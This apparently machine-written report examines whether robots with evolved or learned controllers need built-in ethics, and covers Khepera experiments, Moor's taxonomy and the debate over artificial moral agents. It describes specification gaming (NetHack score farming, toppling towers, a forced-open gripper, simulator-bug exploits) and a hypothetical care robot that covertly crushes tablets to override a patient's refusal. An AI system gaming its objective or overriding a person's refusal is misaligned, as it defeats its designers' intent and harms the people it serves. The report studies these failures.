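# Machine ethics as a design requirement for robots with evolved or learned controllers

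## What evolved and learned controllers are, and what a robot's conscience would be

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines act by ethical standards. An engineer who programs a factory arm line by line can identify the instruction behind each movement and add one that forbids movement near a person. Robots with evolved or learned controllers have no such instructions. Their engineers set a goal, and an automatic search or training process produces a control program to meet it, in the form of a table of numbers that nobody wrote. One response is to build ethical limits into these robots, which supporters often describe as giving the robot a conscience. Judging that proposal requires understanding how these programs arise and thinking carefully about what "conscience" could mean for a machine.

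A robot's controller is the program that turns its sensor readings into movements. Several times a second or faster, it takes in distances or camera images and sends commands to the motors. In the robots this report covers, the controller is usually a neural network, which consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Changing the weights changes the robot's behavior, but an engineer who reads them learns very little about what the robot will do in a given room.

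### The evolutionary loop

Repeated variation and selection produce an evolved controller. A computer first generates a population of candidates, typically networks with random weights, most of them useless. Each candidate drives the robot, or a simulation of it, for a fixed time, and the computer scores its performance with a formula called a fitness function. The computer then creates the next generation from the high scorers, either by copying their weights with small random changes (mutation) or by mixing the weights of two parents (recombination, or crossover). It tests the new generation the same way and repeats the process, which doesn't require anyone to know why a candidate did well.

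In *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) evolved controllers for two simulated e-pucks, wheeled robots about seven centimetres across, which had to find a patch of food that they could detect only by driving over it. Each generation had 48 candidates. The ten best passed unchanged into the next, and the computer bred the other 38 from parents drawn at random from the best 25, sometimes adding random noise to the weights. Fitness was the fraction of time that the robots spent on the food. Every candidate had six one-minute trials per generation. Over 150 generations, the trials add up to 30 days of robot time, but simulating them took about six hours on a desktop computer. Most of the field works in simulation because it saves so much time, although Montes-Gonzalez acknowledges that evolution may exploit flaws in the simulator.

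### A formula for a small wheeled robot

In the early 1990s two researchers ran the whole loop on a physical machine. Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, used Khepera, a round robot 55 millimetres across and 70 grams in weight, with two wheels and eight infrared proximity sensors, six on one side and two on the other. They put it in a ring-shaped corridor, 8 to 12 centimetres wide, inside a box. The controller was tiny: eight inputs from the sensors, two outputs to the motors, and feedback connections between the outputs, so about twenty numbers in all. The fitness function was

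V(1 − √Δv)(1 − i)

with each of the three quantities running from 0 to 1.

V is the average rotation speed of the two wheels. On its own, it would give a high score to a robot that spins on the spot as fast as it can. Δv is the difference between the wheels' signed speeds, rescaled to be positive. It is 0 when both wheels turn equally fast in the same direction, which makes the robot go straight, and 1 when they turn at full speed in opposite directions. The square root penalises small differences heavily, since a Δv of 0.04 cuts the middle term to 0.8. With these two terms alone, a robot could still score well by driving straight at a wall with its wheels turning. The last quantity, i, is the highest proximity sensor reading, so 1 − i shrinks as the robot nears an obstacle.

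Because the terms are multiplied, the score is zero if any one of them is zero. A robot with V = 0.6, Δv = 0.04 and i = 0.3 scores 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.34. If it swerves so that Δv rises to 0.25, the score drops to 0.21.

Each of the 80 candidates in a generation drove the robot for 24 seconds. The computer then sent random speeds to the wheels for five seconds, so that the place where one candidate stopped would not help or hurt the next. A generation took about 39 minutes, and a hundred generations took about 65 hours. In the first generations most candidates turned in place, and the best crept forward at about 2 millimetres a second. By around the fiftieth generation the best were making full laps of the corridor without touching the walls, and after that they improved only in speed.

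Two features of the evolved behaviour appear nowhere in the formula. Khepera can drive equally well in either direction and the formula rewards both alike, yet in every run the robots came to travel with the six-sensor side in front. Candidates that went the other way got stuck in corners or missed a wall at their side, and they soon vanished from the population. The best robots also never exceeded 48 millimetres a second, although the motors allowed 80. The controller received new sensor readings only every 300 milliseconds, and at full speed the robot would have covered 24 millimetres between readings. In the narrowest stretches a centred robot had about 12 millimetres to spare on each side. The formula, the body and the corridor together fixed the behaviour, and the designers had written only the formula. (Evolved behaviour that designers positively did not want comes from the same source.)

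The results were good, which is why engineers find the method attractive. Floreano and Mondada compared their robot with a well-known hand-designed controller for the same task, which stalls when matching sensors on the left and right are equally active. The evolved controllers used their feedback connections to get out of such situations. They also coped with new objects, new lighting and other Kheperas. But Floreano and Mondada found the robot's behaviour hard to predict and control, and they traced this to the same feedback connections.

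Nothing in the formula refers to people. A hand in the corridor would raise i just as a polystyrene wall does. This hardly matters for a 70-gram robot, but a forklift truck evolved on the same formula would lose as much fitness for passing close to a pallet as for passing equally close to a child. Floreano and Mondada deliberately restricted the formula to quantities the robot could measure on itself, so that it could evolve without an outside observer. Such a formula can register harm to a person only if the robot's own sensors can detect it.

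### Learning from reward and from demonstrations

A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on rewards or data. Reward learning usually trains one controller, while evolution works on a population. The robot acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely. Evolution normally waits until a candidate's trial is over and then keeps or discards the whole candidate, whereas reward learning is meant to credit or blame individual actions. The designer's part is much the same in both: Floreano and Mondada's formula could serve as a reward, given every 300 milliseconds, and it would still have no term for people.

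Learning from demonstrations needs no score for success. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions. Training then adjusts the network until its output in each recorded situation is close to the person's action. Designers convey what they want through their choice of examples. If the demonstrators always kept the robot clear of bystanders, it may well learn to do so, although nobody stated a rule. It may also learn to respond to something that merely coincided with that behavior in the examples. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, note that controllers trained on long stretches of past observation can come to rely on cues that do not cause the correct action.

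Vision-language-action models, which Kadam and Parsa survey, now lead this approach. Each starts as a network trained on images and text from the web, and is then trained further to turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. Most recent ones have 3 to 7 billion parameters (weights and similar numbers). Training often combines both kinds of learning. One method, RECAP, trains the controller on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and experts' corrections, using an estimate of how much better than expected each action turned out. Its developers applied it to laundry folding, espresso making and box assembly, and it roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest of these tasks.

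In 2026, evolution is still mostly a research method, used mostly in simulation, while large trained models are moving into commerce. Evolution's scope has grown, and *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (2025) recounts how researchers who began by evolving behaviour went on to evolve bodies together with controllers. Physical systems also exist. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2018) reviews work on groups of robots that exchange and vary their controllers while they work, without a central authority choosing the parents, and continue to do so after deployment. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) deals with running large trained models across factory fleets, and cites announcements by the robot makers Figure, about its work at BMW, and Agility Robotics, about Amazon. Company announcements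 are weak evidence of how well the robots perform. Kadam and Parsa also review evidence that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

### What a conscience is

Philosophers have used "conscience" to mean several things at once. According to Dent's *Conscience* (1998), these include a faculty for knowing moral truths and applying them to oneself, the examination of one's own desires and actions, and the guilt of a bad conscience. Three of the functions philosophers describe matter for machines.

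The first is judging one's own acts. Kant described conscience as an inner court, and Adam Smith as an impartial spectator we imagine watching us. Thomas Aquinas described it as applying a general principle to a particular case. People can misapply a principle, so conscience can err.

Most accounts add that conscience moves us to act, since a judgement that changed nothing would be a poor sort of conscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conscience* gives the example of psychopaths, who on some accounts hold fairly normal moral beliefs but lack a conscience because those beliefs do not connect with any feeling of self-condemnation. Conscience also makes us suffer guilt over what we did, and the prospect of suffering it again helps keep us from repeating the act.

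None of this determines what a conscience approves of. The encyclopedia compares it to an empty box that can hold any moral content, and cites Huckleberry Finn, who feels guilty for helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck's conscience works, but it applies the standards of a slave-owning society. An engineer could likewise build a conscience that works perfectly but enforces dreadful moral standards.

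The judging can carry over to a robot if some part of the system compares the robot's possible acts with a standard. The motive can carry over as a causal link, so that an unfavourable judgement stops or changes the act, whether or not the robot feels anything. Guilt is harder to carry over, though a robot could record a bad outcome and adjust its later behaviour, which is some of what guilt does for people. A working definition can leave guilt out, because we can ask whether a robot can hold back from running someone over without settling whether it can feel remorse. An artificial conscience is then a part of a robot, or a disposition it acquired through training, that judges the robot's possible acts by a standard other than its task and can stop or change them.

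The words "other than its task" matter because the fitness function already scored every Khepera candidate, but only on how well it drove. The scoring also came from outside the robot, after it had acted. The surviving controllers turn away from walls because doing so raised their score, and they would ram walls if that had raised it instead. A conscience in the working sense would have to supply an ethical constraint, a limit that holds even where breaking it would serve the task.

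### Four kinds of ethical machine

Robots can meet ethical standards in weaker and stronger ways, and the usual scale comes from the philosopher James Moor. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* begins with ethical-impact agents, machines whose actions have good or bad consequences for people, whether or not anyone intended them. His example is the robot camel jockey used in Qatar, which reduces the exploitation of children as riders and needs no ethics to do so.

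Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually as safety features. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), the roboticist Alan Winfield gives the example of a robot that stops when it detects a person walking in front of it. Khepera's behavior looks similar, but it is not an implicit ethical agent because its designers rewarded distance from obstacles to get good navigation, not to protect anyone.

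An explicit ethical agent, in Moor's sense, can identify ethically relevant information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Winfield claims that one of his own robots is such an agent. It simulates the results of each action open to it and chooses among them by rules for minimising harm. His claim is generous, because although the robot weighs consequences for people before it acts, Winfield himself says that its rules are hard-coded, that it cannot justify its choices afterwards, and that it is an "ethical zombie". Moor thought that explicit agents might come from conventional programming, neural network training or evolution by a genetic algorithm, so he saw no bar in principle to an evolved ethics.

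Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about something) and free will. Moor's model is the normal adult human, and no machine has reached this level, as Winfield agrees. People dispute whether a machine could be a moral agent in this sense, but Moor saw no need to settle that first. He advised researchers to aim for explicit agents, because full agency was too ambitious a goal for the time being and aiming only for implicit agency was "to be content with too little".

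The working definition of an artificial conscience is less demanding than Moor's target. It includes the robot that stops for pedestrians, provided the stop overrides the task, because part of that robot checks its movements against a standard that doesn't come from the task. It also includes Winfield's robot, which can compare several possible acts and choose a better one, while the first robot can only halt.

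## The argument for building ethics into the robot, and the reply that safety is enough

The case for giving such robots an artificial conscience draws on several writers, and it is easiest to examine as a numbered argument:

1. The robot will act in situations that none of its designers foresaw.
2. Some of the acts open to it there would harm people.
3. Its designers chose a goal and a search or training process, and the behaviour came out of that process.
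4. Nobody outside the robot can catch every harmful act in time to stop it.
5. So whatever prevents those acts must be in the robot.

Step 5 doesn't specify what the "whatever" is. It could be a switch that cuts the motors when the robot bumps into something, or a program that weighs one duty against another. Much of the disagreement in the literature is about which of these a robot needs.

### Where the steps come from

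Rosalind Picard, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in *Affective Computing* (1997) that the more freedom a machine has, the more it needs moral standards. In *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), Allen, Wallach and Smit explained why a machine may surprise its designers. Hundreds of engineers in different companies and design teams may contribute to it, and perhaps none of them understands how the finished system will respond to a complex flow of new inputs. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen later made the case for machine ethics at book length in *Moral Machines* (2009).

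Allen had already published a paper in 2000 with Gary Varner and Jason Zinser, *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent*, and the second step is theirs: a robot that can do useful things on its own can do harmful things too. An artificial moral agent, in this literature, is a machine that makes moral judgements and acts on them. Allen was a philosopher of mind who had worked mostly on animal cognition. In an interview in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), he recalled that he took the idea to Varner, an ethicist, and that he began with a technical question, whether a machine could actually compute what Kant's or Bentham's theory requires. (Hall's *Ethics for Machines* (2000), an essay that opens with Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, dates from the same year.)

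The third step is called second-order engineering, a term from *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021). In ordinary, first-order engineering, people design and build a robot, whereas in second-order engineering they build an evolutionary system that builds the robot. Eiben and colleagues had in mind machines whose bodies also evolve, with printers and assembly arms constructing the offspring, but a training run has the same two layers because engineers build the run and the run produces the controller.

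On this account, people lose influence over the result in two ways. First, chance affects every generation, and large changes can appear suddenly when existing features combine to serve a new function. Second, selection keeps whatever does the task best, regardless of side effects. Eiben and colleagues imagine robots that take houses apart for the stones, or cut up car tyres for the rubber, because this helps them do the job they evolved for.

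The fourth step is mostly about speed. Allen and colleagues began with driverless trains, where a computer may have a fraction of a second to choose a track. A distracted supervisor might need roughly a second just to look up, and in that time a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres. Allen and colleagues concluded that complex autonomous machines would need "ethical subroutines" (a phrase from *Star Trek*) to assess whether their options were acceptable, and that this meant more than ordinary product safety. They set aside the question of whether such a machine would be a genuine moral agent, since for the engineering it only had to act like one.

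### What evolution and learning add

The general case for machine ethics does not need the third step, that nobody wrote the robot's behaviour. A hand-written train controller also meets situations that nobody foresaw, can kill people, and acts faster than a supervisor can. This raises the question of what the third step adds to the argument.

Evolved or learned controllers matter to this argument mainly because they leave little room for supervising a machine in advance. Engineers can read and correct a hand-written program before release, although the work is hard and they miss things. They can do very little of this with the weights of an evolved or trained network. They can still test the robot, but tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to try, so the problem of unforeseen situations returns.

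Winfield doubts that complexity gives any special reason to build moral machines. He has argued that all robots are more or less unpredictable because the world is, especially with people in it. The world does make robots harder to predict, but their controllers can too. Khepera was hard to predict even in a plain corridor with fixed walls, so some of the difficulty came from its own network.

Still, the argument depends mainly on its fourth step, that a person can't always step in. Hardly anyone denies that robots can harm people or that designers fail to foresee things. If a person could always step in, a learned controller would no more need built-in ethics than a crane does. For many robots, a person can step in or a fence can keep people out of reach. The fourth step is therefore true only of some robots in some places, and the conclusion applies only to them.

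Eiben and colleagues rely first on controls outside the robot. They propose that evolving robots should reproduce only in a central facility, where people can count them, test each new one and halt the whole process with a kill switch. They also suggest using simulations to warn of where evolution is heading, although they admit that real robot evolution can't yet be modelled. Values built into the robots come third on their list. But the external controls act on generations. Staff at the facility can refuse to release a robot with a dangerous habit, but they can't stop a released robot's arm in somebody's kitchen a month later. The fourth step of the argument therefore still holds for acts that take seconds.

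Second-order engineering supports building ethics into the robot, but it also makes that harder to do. If evolution or training produces the ethical constraint along with the rest of the behaviour, nobody wrote the constraint either. Eiben and colleagues note that the offspring of evolving robots can lose values their parents had, so somebody would have to check that the values are still present in every new machine. A proposal to build ethics into the robot therefore needs to specify which part of the robot will hold the constraint, and whether evolution or training can change that part.

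The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that the robot will be deployed among people. Steps 1 to 4 describe a robot working there with nobody able to intervene. One can accept all four steps and respond by not deploying the robot there. The best-known critics of artificial moral agents do something close to this.

### Van Wynsberghe and Robbins against moral machines

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) collected the reasons machine ethicists give for their work and rejected every one. They define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons morally about a situation without real-time input from a person, and whose reasoning goes beyond safety and security. Two replies are especially useful. Eight machine ethicists and commentators answered under their own names in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*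 (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), and often disagreed with one another. Formosa and Ryan (2021) answered the critique point by point in *Making Moral Machines*.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins don't object to a robot that stops when it detects a pedestrian, but they reject moral reasoning in the robot. Formosa and Ryan point out that this position amounts to building only what Moor called implicit ethical agents. Under the definition, stopping for a pedestrian already counts as an artificial conscience if it overrides the robot's task, so van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept step 5 and even build such a robot.

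Machine ethicists often claim that moral reasoning in robots is inevitable because robots are entering hospitals, homes and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can work in a morally serious setting without having a moral role. People train therapy dogs to behave safely in nursing homes but don't expect them to reason about ethics. Their main example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and uses the caller's breathing and speech to estimate whether a heart attack is likely. The human operator still decides what to do. They also argue that if every potentially harmful device needed ethics, kettles and fridges would need it too.

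Formosa and Ryan readily accept that some machines that could harm people, such as kettles, should not be moral agents, but they say others should be. The philosopher Fabio Fossa, one of the contributors to Poulsen and colleagues, objected to the Corti example because Corti only assists a person, who still does the job. The question of whether the machine should be a moral agent arises when somebody automates the whole job, including sending the ambulance. If the job requires moral judgement when a person does it, a machine that takes over the whole job takes over that judgement too. Designers could make the machine stop whenever a moral question comes up, but it would then no longer be autonomous, and people would have less reason to want it.

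Winfield builds ethical robots, but he agreed with the critics on this point. He wrote that explicit ethical agents were not inevitable, and in 2019 they existed only as a handful of laboratory prototypes. The numbered argument doesn't depend on inevitability. It assumes only that somebody intends to deploy the robot, and people can decide whether to do that.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that, to prevent harm, engineers have always either made dangerous machines safe or limited where people use them. Lawn mowers have guards, lift doors have sensors, and chainsaws are kept out of nurseries. Machine ethicists, they argue, are the first to propose moral reasoning as the remedy. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also object to the word "moral" because it encourages people to believe, falsely, that the robot cares about them, a belief that may help to sell robots.

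Formosa and Ryan reply that this is a false choice, and they describe three situations that a purely safe machine handles badly. In the first, harm comes from doing nothing, as when a purely safe robot doesn't pull a drowning person out of a river. In the second, protecting one person conflicts with protecting another, as when a robotic triage nurse doesn't have enough medicine for all its patients. In the third, safety conflicts with a different value, such as a patient's right to decide for herself. They add that the robot needs moral judgement in these cases only where passing the decision to a person is impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. This condition repeats the fourth step of the argument.

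The Andersons, Michael, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh, a philosopher, make a related point in their part of Poulsen and colleagues. Ethics is about doing the best act available, and the best act sometimes harms someone. A robot minding a small child might rightly push him over to keep him from running in front of a car. A safety rule against knocking children down would forbid it. (One could write an exception into the rule, of course, and then another.)

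The exchange about complexity bears most directly on learned controllers. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give the example of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program whose designers cannot predict its next move. This creates no moral problem, because AlphaGo can only place stones on a board. They conclude that unpredictable machines belong in restricted settings. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that unpredictability alone creates a need for ethics, because step 3 is as true of AlphaGo as of any robot, yet AlphaGo doesn't need ethics built into it.

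Confining the robot to a restricted space works less well for a car. Robbins later developed the idea under the name "envelopment", which Formosa and Ryan discuss. A dishwasher, for example, works inside a box, which avoids the problems a humanoid robot would pose at the sink. For driverless cars the box would be a zone with special markings and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that this would leave everyone outside the zones with human drivers, who may be more dangerous, and that an animal can still get in or a car break down inside. The first objection assumes that driverless cars would be safer than human drivers on open roads, which someone has to show for each particular car. But they are right that confinement has drawbacks. It barely limits what a warehouse machine can do, but it would prevent nearly all the work of a care robot, which has to be close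 to people.

The remaining reasons on the critics' list give the argument less support. Some machine ethicists hope that moral machines will win public trust. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins find it inconsistent to call a machine unpredictable and ask people to trust it, and Winfield is also sceptical, because nobody has run the field trials that would settle the question. Other machine ethicists say that a moral robot could refuse immoral orders. The critics respond with the case of a driver who has been drinking and is trying to escape a violent partner, but whose car detects the alcohol and won't start. Formosa and Ryan answer that an ordinary breathalyser lock does no better, because it can't consider the driver's situation. Building ethics into a robot also carries a risk, since Winfield and a colleague found that changing less than one line of code could turn an ethical robot into an aggressive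 one.

Another argument is that machines could be better moral reasoners than people because they are impartial and never tire. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that this assumes a known standard of moral truth, and that people who hand over moral decisions may lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan take this risk seriously and treat it as a reason to choose carefully which decisions to hand over. The dispute doesn't affect steps 1 to 5, which would hold even for a robot with mediocre morals, as long as it did less damage than a robot with none.

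### A patient who refuses her medicine

Suppose a care robot brings an elderly woman her heart tablets every evening, and one evening she says no.

Suppose also that its controller learned the job from a reward for each tablet swallowed. Training would then favour whatever got the tablets swallowed, which might include asking twenty times, blocking the door, or crushing the tablet into her yoghurt. The robot never bruises her, and an engineer checking for collisions and trapped fingers would pass it. Formosa and Ryan use a similar case, in which a machine designed only for safety might try to make sure that the patient always takes her medicine, because that is the safest option, and so ignore her right to refuse. In Fossa's harsher version, in Poulsen and colleagues, a patient whose illness has weakened her body but not her judgement decides to stop eating, and the robot goes on feeding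 her, gently and without injury.

If safety means the absence of physical injury, the robot in this example could clearly be safe and still act unethically. But a defender of safety engineering can widen the definition to count forced or covert treatment as a harm. The designers then add a rule that after a refusal, the robot must withhold the medicine and tell the nurse. The robot follows this rule without reasoning, detecting the word "no" much as a lift door detects a foot, and the patient keeps her autonomy. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could endorse this robot without changing their position. The example therefore shows that someone has to consider more than injury, but leaves open whether the robot should do so.

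How well the rule works depends on the circumstances. The woman may be confused because she missed yesterday's dose, in which case her "no" doesn't express a decision. Or the tablet may be a vitamin, and a call to the nurse would be a nuisance and an intrusion. The Andersons have been developing an eldercare robot to handle such cases. It must continually weigh respect for the patient's autonomy against the doctor's instructions, the avoidance of harm, signs that the patient is incapacitated and even the need to recharge its own battery. The Andersons think critics forget that few of these conflicts are matters of life and death. For example, if the patient asks for a fourth glass of wine, and the doctor has asked to be told about heavy drinking because it could signal depression or interfere with a drug, the robot should call the doctor and leave the bottle where it is.

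The philosopher Erica Neely, another contributor, thinks that whether the robot should fetch the wine depends on what the robot is for. If it serves as a spare pair of hands, like a grabbing stick, it should fetch the glass without judging the request. If the patient has accepted it as a guardian of her health, it should probably decline, unless she is dying and her care is now meant to keep her comfortable.

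Alejandro Rosas argues in the same collection that programmers can settle the ethics in advance as long as the robot works in a limited domain with a manageable set of moral rules. The robot then only has to establish the facts. It needs explicit moral reasoning as its knowledge and freedom of movement spread over many domains. This distinction seems right, and it means the dispute depends on the first step of the argument. Designers can foresee nearly everything that matters when the robot serves one patient who takes one tablet and there is a nurse on the phone, so a good rule is enough. They can't do this for a household with visitors, a new prescription every month and a patient whose mind is failing, because the patient will at some point refuse in a way that the rule for refusals doesn't cover.

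Poulsen proposes a compromise in which safety always comes first and the robot makes ethical choices within the limits safety sets. His example is a powered wheelchair that hands control to an impatient user, because she values her independence, and takes it back when she is about to hit something or someone. This is sensible for the wheelchair but does not carry over easily to the tablets, where the user endangers only herself, through the same choice the robot is supposed to respect. If her physical safety always came first, the robot would again crush her tablets into yoghurt. Whether to put safety first is itself an ethical decision, and the answer has to depend on who bears the risk.

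### Safety engineering, and the roboticist's own conscience

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy opposed machine ethics most strongly, in a 2013 paper subtitled *Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach*. He considered it misguided to try to let machines make ethical decisions, and proposed a science of safety engineering instead. He thought we need machines that are safe and obey the law, not ones that debate right and wrong. He challenged researchers to develop intelligent systems that could prove their own safety, even while improving themselves.

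The argument that safety is enough has considerable merit. People agree far more readily on what counts as a crushed hand than on what counts as a good death. The law also already settles some of the questions that machine ethicists claim as their own. In many countries a competent adult may refuse treatment, so a robot that followed the law would respect the refusal without needing a principle of autonomy. Requiring a proof of safety that still holds after a machine improves itself also suits robots whose controllers keep changing.

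It is difficult to prove that an evolved or trained network is safe, because its behaviour can be hard to predict even when the network is tiny. A proof also requires a definition of safety. Somebody has to decide whether covert medication counts as a breach, and which of two patients the robot should reach first when no law covers the case. Safety engineering moves these decisions from the robot to the people who write the specification, as Yampolskiy would want.

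Keith Miller, Marty Wolf and Frances Grodzinsky reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *This "Ethical Trap" Is for Roboticists, Not Robots* (2017). They examined the publicity around an experiment of Winfield's in which a robot tried to keep others from falling into a hole, and could not always save everyone. They thought it misleading to describe this as ethical decision-making. Formosa and Ryan quote them as saying that making the robot "more ethical" would not solve its problem, whereas making it more capable would, since a faster robot could save everyone. In their view, roboticists are responsible for the robot's behaviour and must do the ethical work, which includes being honest about what the machine does.

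Formosa and Ryan accept that better machines face fewer dilemmas, but argue that some remain. For example, a triage robot may not have enough medicine for every patient, however well it is engineered. They are right, but this establishes less than they want, because a hospital committee can decide the order of priority beforehand and the robot can apply it. The committee can do this only for cases it has imagined.

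Machine ethicists mostly agree that the duty belongs to humans. The Andersons want blame for a machine's unethical behaviour to fall on its designers and builders, and they see it as an advantage that robots lack the qualities needed to bear that blame. Winfield holds that intention makes an act ethical. Robots have no intentions but their designers do, and he calls an ethical robot "an instantiation of those good intentions".

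This is a fair description of a hand-written program, but in second-order engineering the designer sets up a search that produces the controller. The designer of an evolved care robot may intend it to respect patients, write a fitness function that seems to express that intention, and get a controller that scores well for some other reason. Ben Byford, who hosts a podcast on machine ethics, raised this objection to Winfield in the same collection. He wrote that if designers create a moral agent by machine learning, the result may be a black box whose intentions nobody can examine, however good the designers' own intentions are. This difficulty is also one source of what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

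Eiben and colleagues conclude that in second-order engineering, ethical and safety concerns should become design principles and methodological guidelines for the people who build the process that produces the controller. The designer has to ask whether anything in the fitness function or reward refers to people, whether the trials ever put a person in the robot's way, what the demonstrators did that she would not want copied, and whether to release the result at all. Khepera's designers could leave people out of their formula without wronging anybody, but the designers of a forklift could not.

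Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky are right about who has the duty, and their point is compatible with step 5. But the designer makes ethical judgments before the robot acts, and so can't consider tonight's refusal. If the robot is alone with the patient, the designer can fulfill the duty only by building something into the machine that will consider it.

### Keeping the robot out

The numbered argument does not mention the option of not using the robot. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask for a moratorium on selling robots that claim to have ethical reasoning skills, until machine ethicists produce better reasons for them. Winfield thought this premature in 2019, because nobody had begun to develop such robots commercially. The moratorium would also miss robots whose makers don't claim that they reason ethically, such as a care robot trained to get patients to swallow tablets, with no constraint beyond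 collision avoidance. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would presumably want other rules to cover that robot, and those rules would have to specify what it must not do to a patient who refuses.

In the Andersons' more targeted version, a machine should not function autonomously in a domain where there is no consensus about how it ought to behave in the situations it might face. They look to ethicists for that consensus and think many everyday domains have enough of it. They would therefore allow a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine, but not one that has to settle a question on which ethicists still disagree. Allen and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2006, writing that if people proved unable to develop or manage moral machines well enough, the proper response was more human intervention and less reliance on autonomous systems.

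Formosa and Ryan object that people have to make ethical decisions despite disagreement, and that machines can do the same. A driverless car in an unavoidable crash will do something, even if philosophers disagree about what it should do. Formosa and Ryan think the lives such cars could save are a strong reason to build them before the disagreement is settled. The Andersons argue similarly in their own field, where there are too few carers. They hold that developing machines to do the work is ethically better than leaving it undone, provided the machines behave ethically.

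The harm in keeping the robot out therefore depends on who would do the work instead. If a nurse can visit the woman with the heart tablets, waiting does very little harm. If nobody would come, a robot that handles most refusals well and telephones somebody about the rest may be the kinder choice, even though ethicists would disagree about some of the cases. The Andersons' rule does need an addition for evolved and learned controllers, because consensus about what the robot should do is enough only when the designers can write that behaviour in directly. When a search produces the behaviour, people also need grounds for believing that the controller will do what they agreed on.

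## How evolved and learned controllers depart from what designers meant

An evolved or learned controller can score well on the measure its designers chose and still behave in ways they did not want. Researchers have been reporting such cases since the 1990s, mostly in simulated robots and software. The case for building ethics into a robot would be much weaker if designers could choose a sensible measure and trust evolution or training to produce what they intended.

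### Specification gaming

Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated goal through behaviour the designer did not want. Researchers who train systems on rewards more often call it reward hacking. Both names suggest cheating, though the system may have no way to detect that the designer wanted something else. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 surprising results from across machine learning and introduces the problem with programs trained to play NetHack, a dungeon game. A player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface. Wins are so rare that a program rewarded only for winning would have almost nothing to learn from, so researchers usually train on the game's points, which a player also earns by killing monsters and collecting gold. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring programs stayed near the top of the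 dungeon and repeatedly killed monsters.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives Skalse and colleagues' formal definition of a hackable reward. If R is the reward the designers coded and R\* is the reward that would capture what they want, R is hackable when a controller can improve its score on R while its score on R\* gets worse. By this definition, most rewards in practical use are hackable to some degree, but that alone doesn't show that a search will find such controllers.

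Evolutionary search often exploits gaps between R and R\* because the computer compares candidates by R alone. If a loophole scores slightly better than the intended behaviour, the candidates that use it leave more offspring. The search also tests many candidates. The Khepera run tested 8,000 controllers, 80 in each of a hundred generations. If one controller in a thousand contained a particular loophole, and each candidate was an independent draw, the chance of missing the loophole in all 8,000 would be about 1 in 3,000. Real candidates descend from one another, so this is only a rough guide, but it explains why an ordinary run can find a loophole that no designer would stumble on.

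### Falling towers and a jammed gripper

Loopholes are often easier to reach than the behaviour the designer wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) makes this point in a collection of 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. One of the oldest comes from Karl Sims, who in 1994 evolved creatures made of connected blocks and the small neural networks that moved their joints. He wanted the creatures to walk or crawl, and scored each one on its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds.

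Sims's creatures evolved to be tall and stiff, and they fell over. Some added a somersault to get further. If a rigid tower ten metres tall topples without its foot slipping, its centre moves about five metres sideways, an average of half a metre a second over a ten-second trial. A tower twice as tall scores twice as much. Growing taller only requires changing the size of a block, while walking requires several joints to push in the right order. Sims fixed the problem by giving the creatures time to fall before he started measuring.

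Peter Krcah later tried to evolve jumping. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but sometimes it produced a tall tower that did not move. Krcah therefore changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest, since a tower's lowest block stays on the ground. But the new score also rewarded falling over. Some creatures, made of a few heavy blocks on top of a long pole, scored nearly ten times better by kicking their foot off the ground and falling head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

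In another case, Ecarlat and colleagues evolved controllers for a robot arm that had to move a small box to as many different places on a table as possible. They disabled the gripper so that the controllers could not open or close it, and expected the arm to push the box about clumsily. Evolution produced controllers that struck the box with the gripper at an angle that forced the fingers open around it. The arm could then carry the box much as before. Nothing in the score discouraged gripping, so disabling the gripper blocked only the methods the researchers had thought of. Disabling one of a robot's commands to keep it harmless could fail in the same way.

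Some of the behaviours in the collection could occur only in a simulator. In one of Sims's experiments, creatures touched two corners of their own bodies together in a way that triggered an error in the collision code, which threw them into the air. A physical robot making the same movement would stay on the ground. The falling towers, however, relied only on gravity, so a real machine optimised for the same score could fall over for the same reason. Testing on hardware will expose a trick that depends on a simulator bug, but one that exploits the score can still work there.

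### Robots that stopped showing where the food was

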